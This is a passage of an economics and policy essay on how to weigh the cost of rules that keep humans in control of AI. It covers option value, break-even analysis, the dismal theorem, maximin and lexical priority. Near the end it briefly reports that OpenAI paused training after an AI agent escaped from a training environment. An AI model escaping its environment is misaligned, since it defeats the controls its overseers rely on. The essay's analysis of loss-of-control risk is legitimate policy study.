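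In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) gave participants a simpler choice, between betting on themselves and betting on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. In the procedure described in their 2012 working paper, participants, most of them students, saw ten logic questions from their own quiz and ten from their partner's for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each one. They then made ten choices between two bets, one on each person, with a prize of $20. The estimates let the experimenters separate a taste for control from overconfidence.

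Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 percent of choices. Based on their own estimates, they would have done so in 56.4 percent if they had cared only about money. The average participant would give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control, or $0.62 to $1.19 in the working paper. However, the most common premium was zero, and some participants would pay to avoid control.

The experiments don't justify applying these percentages to GDP per head. Eight to 15 percent of the American figure would be about $6,800 to $12,800 a year, far above the $1,000 premium calculated earlier, but that estimate could be too high or too low.

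Participants paid to control their own payoff, whereas a citizen of a large country almost never decides anything alone. Collective agency mostly means accepting decisions that other people helped to make, and often being outvoted. Someone with a strong taste for personal control might dislike it. The bets were also small, and losing one had no effect on the next choice. A society that loses the power to change course loses it for many later decisions and for people who aren't yet born, so the premium could be much too low as an estimate of that loss.

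Token control may satisfy the same preference. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly influence the result. This suggests that an insurer could satisfy its customers with a button that has almost no effect. The amount people would pay to feel in control is therefore a poor estimate of what actual control is worth. The RAND metrics record who can settle a decision, but they don't give that control a monetary value either.

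### What a menu of choices is worth

Economic theory can also value the freedom to choose by looking at how people choose between menus. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who select a set of options now and pick one item from it later. Someone who is sure what they will want should value a menu only for its best item. But people often prefer a combined menu to either of its parts. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, such people choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. In a simple version,

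value of a menu = sum over possible future tastes of (probability of the taste × value of the best item for that taste)

The table applies this to appeals against a public authority. People don't yet know whether they will come to care more about being heard by a person or about getting a fast answer, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

| Menu | If they care more about a hearing | If they care more about speed | Expected value |
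|---|---|---|---|
| Human hearings only | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| AI decisions only | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Both available | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

Keeping human hearings available alongside AI is worth 3 more than offering AI alone, so society should pay at most 3 to keep them. Unlike the earlier option-value example, this one requires only that people find out what they want, not that they get new evidence about whether AI is safe.

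As Sadowski (2013) explains in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, the method's standard models can't distinguish how likely a taste is from how strong it is. Suppose the wish for a hearing were half as likely but twice as strong, and the numbers for the other taste fell by a third to offset its higher probability. Every menu in the table would keep the same expected value. An observer who saw only people's choices between menus therefore couldn't tell a common, mild wish for human hearings from a rare, intense one. Sadowski solves this by letting choices between menus depend on observable circumstances, which can reveal what people believe.

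Adaptation is a further problem because the formula assumes that people's future tastes don't depend on the menu they get. If removing human hearings made everyone stop wanting them, the AI-only menu would be worth 9 instead of 6.5, and keeping both would add only 0.5. The more a policy changes people's tastes in this way, the lower the estimated value of the option it removed.

Kreps's formula also gives no value to an option that nobody would ever take. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* separates uncertainty about future preferences from an intrinsic preference for freedom of choice, and only the second can explain why someone would value such an option. A people might never want to dismiss the AI systems that run its government and still care a great deal about being able to. This is Pettit's concern again, and a defender of human control who shares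 it needs an argument that doesn't rest only on the value of flexibility.

### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis avoids putting a price on human control. The analyst starts from the known cost of a rule and calculates how much its unpriced benefit would have to be worth to justify that cost. The US Office of Management and Budget recommended the method in its 2003 guidance to federal agencies for rules with important effects that can't be valued in money. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, discuss it as one way to assess AI regulation, along with real options and the precautionary principle.

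In the earlier example, physician review cost the insurer $30 a claim and was worth $20 to patients, a net cost of $10. Assume that a national mandate covers 50 million claims a year and that one in ten ends in a refusal.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Net cost of the mandate (50 million × $10) | $500 million a year |
| Cost for each of 340 million residents | about $1.50 a year |
| Cost for each of 5 million refusals | $100 |

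For the mandate to break even, having a qualified person rather than a machine decide to refuse someone care must be worth $100 on average. This $100 can't include the value of better medical decisions, because the $20 already covers that. It has to come from what the analysis left out, such as having a person who must answer for the refusal, or a profession that could take the work back.

Legislators would still have to decide whether that is worth $100, but the calculation gives them a question they can answer. Many people would probably say yes, though they might change their minds if the inputs changed. If AI improved until patients would accept only $5 for the added risk, the net cost would rise to $25 a claim and the break-even value to $250 a refusal. If hurried physicians properly checked only 6 percent of refusals, as in the earlier case of 24 files out of 400, the original $500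 million would buy 300,000 real decisions at nearly $1,700 each. An analyst should therefore count the decisions people actually make rather than the signatures.

Break-even analysis can count lives instead of money. By the highest estimate on the *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, a rule requiring human drivers in Washington would cause 44 additional deaths a year. Its defenders would have to argue that human driving adds enough to people's control over their society to justify those deaths. That is very hard to believe, because residents of a city with self-driving cars can still elect their council and change their traffic laws.

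The method is only as reliable as the cost estimate, and many of the costs here are uncertain. Someone defending a rule can also always claim that the missing benefit is just large enough to justify it. But they have to claim that the benefit of that particular rule is worth a stated sum, and other people can judge how plausible that is.

### Why a loss without a price can still be outweighed

Pricing something requires an exact rate at which it exchanges for money, but judging that something else outweighs it requires only a comparison in a particular case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2025) sets out an argument that shows how such comparisons could be possible without an exact rate. Raz describes a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly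 better legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too. Philosophers disagree about why. Some think "better" is a vague word, while Chang thinks the careers are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal.

The salary still matters under each of these explanations. An unpaid legal career would be worse than the musical one for most people, and many would become lawyers if the salary were much higher. But there is no exact salary at which the answer changes.

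Legislators might likewise agree that a mandate for human review of refusals is worth more than $50 and less than $5,000 per refusal, but be unable to be more precise. They should then keep the mandate if review costs $20 per refusal and repeal it if review costs $10,000. At $100, they should keep it only if they can narrow the range enough to justify it, or if they vote to keep it when neither option is clearly better. Critics who ask how much benefit, at most, is worth giving up can fairly expect a range like this, even from a defender who thinks an exact price makes no sense.

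Sagoff, the strongest critic of pricing discussed here, accepts that principles have costs. The introduction to his book *The Economy of the Earth* discusses a lawsuit that farmers near Albany, New York, brought against a cement plant that covered their land with dust. The court made the plant pay damages but let it stay open, because closing it would have cost far more than the dust did. Sagoff thinks pollution can violate people's rights even when the polluter pays for the damage. But he recognises that banning all pollution would bring the economy to a halt. He wants society to balance principle and prosperity case by case, without measuring either in terms of the other.

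His shorter essay suggests a rule for doing so. Society should make the cheapest reductions in pollution first and stop when each further improvement starts to cost much more. A government could protect human capacity in the same way, starting with cheap measures such as keeping records before it considered reserving whole occupations for people. It could see where the cost began to climb without knowing what control is worth in dollars.

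If having no price meant that nothing could outweigh a loss, there would be no limit on how much mandates could cost. The idea would also be self-defeating, because many people say that human lives have no price either. If a rule protected human control but led to deaths, both keeping it and repealing it would then be wrong, since each would sacrifice something that nothing may outweigh. To avoid this, a defender has to say which of the two matters more, and by how much. Saying that control always comes first, whatever else is lost, gives it lexical priority, and none of the four arguments against pricing establishes that.

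## Do these arguments justify any cost?

Defenders of human control can answer any evidence of harm by claiming that losing control would be even worse. Suppose critics show that requiring human drivers leads to 44 additional deaths a year in a city, the highest estimate for Washington. A defender can reply that a society that hands over its driving is on the way to handing over everything. If the rule turns out to cause ten times as many deaths, the defender can say that losing control would be ten times worse than anyone had assumed.

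Critics say that this reply can defend any rule, whatever the evidence. Years without harm don't count against it, because the predicted loss is always in the future. A mandate burdens people who are easy to identify, such as patients who wait longer for a diagnosis, to protect people who may never need protecting. Opponents of mandates can also use the reply by claiming that slowing AI risks a catastrophe that only better AI could prevent, and they can make that loss as large as they like. Because the reply can justify both a mandate and its opposite, it gives no reason to choose either.

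### Arguments that already contain a limit

The objection fails against the option value argument once defenders have to state their inputs. In the critics' own example of lift operators, suppose there had been a 10 percent chance that automatic lifts would prove dangerous and do harm worth 100 a year until operators returned, and that owners could have retrained operators within a month. The expected loss from automating immediately would have been about 0.8. If automation saved 50 a year in wages, keeping the operators while waiting for evidence would have been worthwhile only if the evidence arrived within six days.

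A defender of these arguments could still exaggerate, but others can check most of the inputs. Researchers can time how long people take to relearn a job, count how often reviewers override a system, and see whether a law survives lobbying. The size of the loss is much harder to check, so critics have most reason to be suspicious of that estimate.

The insurance argument did not justify mandates that slow growth by a percentage point a year, because they would have had to remove more than four-fifths of the risk of losing control to be worthwhile. But if the analyst had valued control ten times as highly, removing about 9 percent of that risk would have been enough.

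The argument from lost skills has a limit too, since even a permanent loss raised the ceiling only to 33 in the earlier example. The argument from collective agency also has a limit, although it is a rough range rather than an exact figure.

The limit disappears only if a defender makes the loss unlimited, ignores how likely it is, or refuses to weigh it against anything else.

### Losses with no upper bound

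In 2003, Nick Bostrom calculated how much is lost by delaying space settlement if future people count as much as people alive today. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so each second of delay in settling the galaxies near ours forgoes more than ten trillion lives, on his more conservative estimate. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of losing that future matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point adds ten million years to its expected length, so it is worth a delay of ten million years.

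This argument does limit the delay it can justify, but few mandates would reach that limit. A mandate that delayed AI's benefits by ten years would break even if it lowered the risk by one part in 100 million, an effect too small for any study to detect.

Stakes this large also make the argument unstable, because a small change in the probabilities can reverse its conclusion. Suppose a mandate has a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps because slower progress leaves other dangers in place for longer. By this argument, the expected reduction in risk is worth 20 years of delay. If the two percentages were swapped, society should accept 20 years of delay to get rid of the mandate. For most human-role mandates, nobody knows the probabilities precisely enough to tell which case applies.

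Bostrom's argument also covers only extinction and permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential, so it doesn't apply to the loss of a profession that takes 20 years to rebuild. The benefit of reducing the risk is also smaller if only existing people count. Bostrom reasoned that if people alive in 2003 couldn't expect to benefit from settling space, extinction would deprive each of the world's six billion people of about 40 years of life. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then be worth as much as saving about 60 million people, which is a very large but finite benefit.

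The limit on the cost these arguments justify can also disappear without any appeal to distant generations. This would happen if there were an endless series of possible disasters, each half as likely as the one before and three times as bad.

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 300 | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| 900 | 0.25% | 2.25 |
| 2,700 | 0.125% | 3.4 |
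| Continuing without end | Halves each time | Grows by half each time |

The chance that any of these disasters happens is only 2 percent, but the expected loss is infinite, and so is the cost ceiling. If each disaster were only one and a half times as bad as the one before, each would add less to the expected loss than the last, and the ceiling would be 4.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) derived a result of this kind, which economists call the dismal theorem. It concerns "fat-tailed" risks, in which probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman expects such risks wherever experience is limited. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide it is, and a few past observations can't rule out a very wide one. Averaging over the possible widths gives extreme outcomes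 more weight than using the single best estimate of the width would.

The theorem combines these tails with a common assumption about risk aversion. Leaving aside ordinary discounting, the amount of consumption that people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future is

average of (future consumption / present consumption)^(−η)

where η measures how risk-averse they are. If η is 2 and a disaster cuts consumption to a hundredth of today's level, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as it is now. With a fat tail, disasters become more severe faster than they become rare, and the average is infinite. Taken literally, this means that people should pay almost anything now to guarantee themselves a little more in the worst case.

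Weitzman used 22 climate studies to estimate that the chance of eventual warming above 10°C is about 5 percent and above 20°C about 1 percent. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Evidence about a society's loss of control over AI is even weaker, because it is largely experts' guesses.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded that the theorem's conditions don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. He explained that the theorem requires strong risk aversion as well as fat tails. If there is a limit to how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth, even to someone who has almost nothing, its average value is finite. Robert Pindyck later made a similar point and added that, with such a limit, a fat-tailed risk needn't justify more spending than a thin-tailed one.

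Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that Nordhaus was criticising a kind of utility function that his own climate models use. He added that economists choose their formula for climate damage mainly because it is familiar. Many formulas fit the damage expected from mild warming equally well but predict very different damage from extreme warming. Defenders and critics of mandates face the same problem, because they can learn very little about the harm from losing control of a government from the harm caused by a few thousand wrongful refusals of care.

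To keep the average finite, Weitzman put a value on the survival of civilisation, much as regulators put a value on a life. He didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has, but he warned that this value is presumably very large and that the results depend heavily on it.

In the series of disasters above, the ceiling is about 19 if no loss can exceed 10,000, and about 114 if the cap is a million. A cap therefore restores a limit, but the limit depends on the size of the cap, which someone still has to defend.

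An infinite expected loss helps a defender less than it might seem. If a mandate halves the probability of every disaster in the series, the expected loss is infinite both with and without the mandate, so cost-benefit analysis can't rank the two. The defender could compare only the probabilities, but that gives control lexical priority, which has its own problems.

### Precaution that forbids every choice

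Under the precautionary principle, regulators should act against a serious danger before science has fully established it. Governments adopted the best-known version at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It states that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage, so this version includes a limit on cost. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and campaigners signed in 1998, doesn't mention cost and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

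The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that eliminating one worst case can impose high costs, remove large benefits and create uncertain risks of its own. In earlier books he concluded that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including restriction. For example, the principle would forbid a hospital from letting AI read X-rays without a radiologist, because nobody can prove that this won't erode radiologists' skills. It would also forbid keeping human readers, because nobody can prove that this is safe either, since they may miss tumours that the AI would find. The principle seems to offer guidance only because people apply it to the danger they already have in mind.

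Sunstein has proposed two narrower principles. For irreversible harms, he argues that regulators should pay extra to keep their options open until they know more, which is the reasoning behind quasi-option value. For catastrophic harms, in his view, they should add a margin of safety even when they can't estimate the probability reliably. They would still have to consider what the precaution costs, whether it creates new dangers, and whether something cheaper would work. Either principle can support a human-role mandate or reject one that costs too much.

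### Planning for the worst case

Option value and insurance calculations require a probability, and there may be no reliable estimate of how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations where people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. One proposal for such cases is the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

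In the two-period example, delegating now brings an immediate benefit B and may cause a loss of 60, so its worst outcome is B − 60. A government that waits and learns the truth can do no worse than 0. Maximin therefore favours waiting whenever B is below 60, whereas the ceiling was 12 when the probability of harm was 20 percent. In effect, maximin sets that probability to 1. The ceiling is still finite because the loss is bounded, but evidence that harm is very unlikely doesn't lower it.

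The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the safe minimum, and could face outcomes they can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his illustration, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, an extra $50 is a poor reason to choose A. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so regulators don't have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

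The condition about gains limits how much a mandate can sacrifice. A physician review mandate that costs each resident $1.50 a year could meet the condition, but one that held back a cure for a common cancer could not, because people care a great deal about what they would lose. Sunstein makes the same point about AI in general, arguing that eliminating all its worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

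Critics often say maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes people know the probabilities. He also rejects Milton Friedman's view that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to everything. An observer could infer probabilities from the behaviour of Sunstein's two Labradors, but that wouldn't show that the dogs never face real uncertainty.

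He takes more seriously the objection that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say that a probability lies within some range, which is enough for many decisions. If the chance of losing 60 is between 1 and 5 percent, the ceiling is between 0.6 and 3. Anywhere in that range, a mandate that costs 0.5 is worth keeping and one that costs 4 isn't. The answer depends on the exact probability, which nobody knows, only if the mandate costs between 0.6 and 3.

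Even without probabilities, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. He imagines a technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Following maximin would mean banning it, but a society that can easily absorb a $10 million loss should probably allow it. He also notes that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which earlier writers chose as good cases for maximin, now look badly out of date as examples.

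In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) applies maximin to AI, drawing on a longer article with Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin. Tokson argues that when a technology with uncertain costs and benefits poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe, regulating to reduce the risk is better than waiting for precise figures. Governments already regulate climate change and pandemics without such figures. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or an equivalent catastrophe. The median in the 2023 survey described earlier was 5 percent, so this majority depends on how the question was worded or who answered it.

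Tokson is answering the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, who argue that governments shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They include forecasts of extinction from AI among these beliefs, because no past event is similar enough to base a probability on. Tokson replies that this standard would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He also says forecasters can break the scenario into parts that do have precedents. For example, AI already exceeds people at some tasks, some systems have pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and more capable species have driven others to extinction. Forecasters can then multiply their estimates for each part to get a probability for the whole.

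The first reply is convincing, but the second weakens the case for maximin, which is meant for regulators who have no usable probability. If forecasters can get one by multiplying the chances of the three parts, regulators should use it. For example, chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent multiply to 3 percent, which regulators can use to set an ordinary cost ceiling. If the parts are too uncertain to multiply, the expert survey that Tokson relies on is weak evidence too.

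Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judged that AI's uncertain benefits outweighed its uncertain harms. He also discusses basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced AI, which would cost far less than reserving whole occupations for people.

Maximin gives no special support to mandates if keeping people in control has a terrible worst case of its own. For example, human officials might respond too slowly to a pandemic that a faster AI system would have stopped. If this outcome is worse than anything delegation could bring, maximin favours delegating, however unlikely the pandemic is. Sunstein also imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If removing each one cost 5 percent of output, removing twenty would use up everything the society produces.

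### Putting control before everything else

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made a statement that sounds like lexical priority. They wrote that they would rather give up on superintelligence altogether than create it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They added that every leading AI company should be willing to make the same commitment.

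Someone could agree with this without giving control lexical priority. The sentence compares two certain outcomes: never building superintelligence, and building it in a way that gives up control. A person who values the benefits of superintelligence at 100 and counts the loss of control as a loss of 1,000 would also choose never to build it. But the same person would accept a 5 percent risk of losing control, because the expected loss would be 50, which is less than the benefits.

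Lexical priority is much stricter. It requires choosing whichever policy has the lowest risk to control, and considering other benefits only when policies are exactly tied on that risk. Suppose that letting AI read some X-rays, instead of having radiologists read them all, would save 20,000 lives a year but raise the risk of losing control from 1.000 percent to 1.001 percent. Lexical priority would require keeping the radiologists, even if AI would save 20 million lives.

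In practice, no two policies carry exactly the same risk, so the other benefits would never count. A government would have to keep moving money from hospitals and schools into oversight as long as each transfer lowered the risk at all. Since nobody can estimate such risks to a thousandth of a percentage point, errors in the estimates would determine most of its policies.

Standard theories of rational choice rule out lexical priority through an assumption called continuity. Suppose people would most like to have both control and a cure for cancer, but would rather have control alone than lose control. Continuity implies that they would accept some small enough chance of losing control to get the cure, while lexical priority rules out even a one-in-a-trillion chance. Most people don't give even their own lives this kind of priority, since they will cross a busy road to visit a friend. Sunstein,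 quoting the economist David Kelsey, notes a common complaint that such rules allow a small improvement in one objective to justify large sacrifices in all the others.

Strict priority for control doesn't clearly favour restricting AI either. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. A regime with that much power could take control away from most people. Anyone who puts control first therefore has to compare this risk with the risk from building superintelligence, and may find that neither course is safe.

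The 2026 statement can't be meant as strict lexical priority. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's warning that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Every step towards such a system would add some risk, so strict priority would forbid every step. Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains the statement, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The post proposes limits that loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and it would require proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold, which is a lower standard than no added risk.

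Constantin notes that the post doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a competitive cost, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. But Downes has a point about the missing figures, because without a stated threshold, people can use a commitment to control to excuse almost any risk or justify almost any cost.

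Rawls used lexical priority more carefully. He ranked basic liberties above economic gains, but only in societies with reasonably favourable conditions, and he applied the ranking to the design of basic institutions. A similar rule could forbid a government from selling its citizens' right to replace it, at any price, without forbidding every policy that made losing that right slightly more likely.

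### Ways to restore a limit

The simplest way to keep these arguments from justifying any cost is to cap the loss. American agencies value a life at $10 million, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at $3,400 trillion, or about 118 years of US output. Even if losing control of AI were as bad as all of them dying, a mandate that lowered the probability of that loss by one in a million would be worth at most $3.4 billion. Counting future people raises the cap, but it stays finite as long as their number and the value of their lives are finite.

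Regulators could also keep remote dangers from dominating every decision by ignoring any risk below a probability threshold, such as one in 10,000. But small risks add up, so if an agency approves 1,000 delegations, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of ending human control, the combined risk is about 9.5 percent. A company could even divide a large delegation into steps that each fall below the threshold. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, humans lose control through many small decisions, so a threshold for single decisions would miss the danger. Regulators would have to limit the total risk and count each approval against that limit.

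Critics can also demand evidence that a mandate works. Without that requirement, even the faintest chance that a rule will help is enough to justify it when the possible loss is unlimited. If a trial showed that hurried physicians catch only a twentieth of an AI system's wrongful refusals, defenders could count only that twentieth as a benefit. New mandates have no record yet and would struggle to meet this standard, so legislators could adopt cheap ones with an expiry date and test them in the meantime.

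Environmental economists developed a rule for losses that they couldn't price. In 1952, Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard of conservation, under which society keeps enough of a species or other natural resource to avoid losing it irreversibly. Richard Bishop later limited the rule, stating that society should meet the standard unless the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large.

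American law on endangered species once lacked that exception. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that the Endangered Species Act barred completion of the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter. The court found that Congress had meant to save species "whatever the cost". Congress responded by creating a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions. The committee refused to exempt Tellico, partly because the dam wasn't worth finishing even on economic grounds, and Congress then exempted it by a separate law. The case suggests that a rule with no limit on cost may not survive once people see the cost. It also shows that politicians can grant an exception even when it makes no economic sense.

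A safe minimum of human capacity would be the fewest experts, teachers and records needed to rebuild a profession. In the earlier insurance example, reserving a tenth of the claims for trainees and their teachers would cost about $50 million a year instead of $500 million. Legislators could keep that minimum unless its cost exceeded a figure they had announced in advance.

The weakness of this standard is the word "unacceptable". If it means "greater than the benefits", the rule is just cost-benefit analysis, and if it has no agreed meaning, defenders can insist that every cost is acceptable. The standard is still useful because it shifts the burden of proof to those who want to let the last experts go. They must show that keeping the experts costs too much, and an accountable body has to decide in public.

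The last remedy is to compare a mandate with cheaper ways of keeping control. This limits the price even for people who would pay anything to keep it. Suppose a full mandate costs 100 and lowers the risk of losing control from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, while a reserve of trained people costs 10 and lowers it to 0.82 percent. Going from the reserve to the full mandate costs another 90 and removes only 0.02 percentage points more, at 81 times the reserve's cost per point. If spending that 90 on protecting AI systems from theft would remove 0.05 points instead, someone who cared only about control should choose the reserve and the extra security.

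In 2015, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worthwhile on its own. Money spent on averting one leaves people poorer and less able to pay to avert the others. A defender of human control who sets no limit on the price of a single mandate may therefore end up with less control overall.

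The table shows which arguments limit the cost of a mandate.

| Argument | Does it imply a ceiling? | What sets the ceiling | What evidence would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-option value | Yes | Probability and size of the loss, the chance that people can't reverse it, and the chance that control lasts | People relearn the work quickly, waiting teaches little, or reviewers approve decisions unread |
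| Slow recovery of human capacity | Yes | Harm done during the recovery, plus the cost of rebuilding | A small teaching core can restore the role within a few years |
| Insurance | Yes, if the value of control is finite | Value of control, probability of losing it, and share of the risk removed | Lower forecasts of the risk, or mandates that remove little of it |
| Collective agency | Yes, but only as a rough range | Citizens' judgment of what a particular rule preserves | Appeals or elections protect people's power as well as the mandate does |
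| Concern for all future generations | Yes, but usually too high to matter | Length and value of the future, and the change in the risk of losing it | The mandate leaves that risk unchanged or raises it |
| Dismal theorem | No, unless someone caps the loss | The value placed on civilisation | Observations that make extreme outcomes less plausible |
| Strong precautionary principle | No, and it can forbid the mandate too | Nothing | None, because it ignores cost |
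| Maximin | Yes, if the worst loss is bounded | Size of the worst loss | The worst case is milder than feared or isn't credible, or the mandate has a terrible worst case of its own |
| Lexical priority for control | No | Nothing | Only evidence that the mandate fails to reduce the risk to control |
| Safe minimum standard | Yes | The cost that legislators declare unacceptable | A smaller reserve would preserve the same skills |
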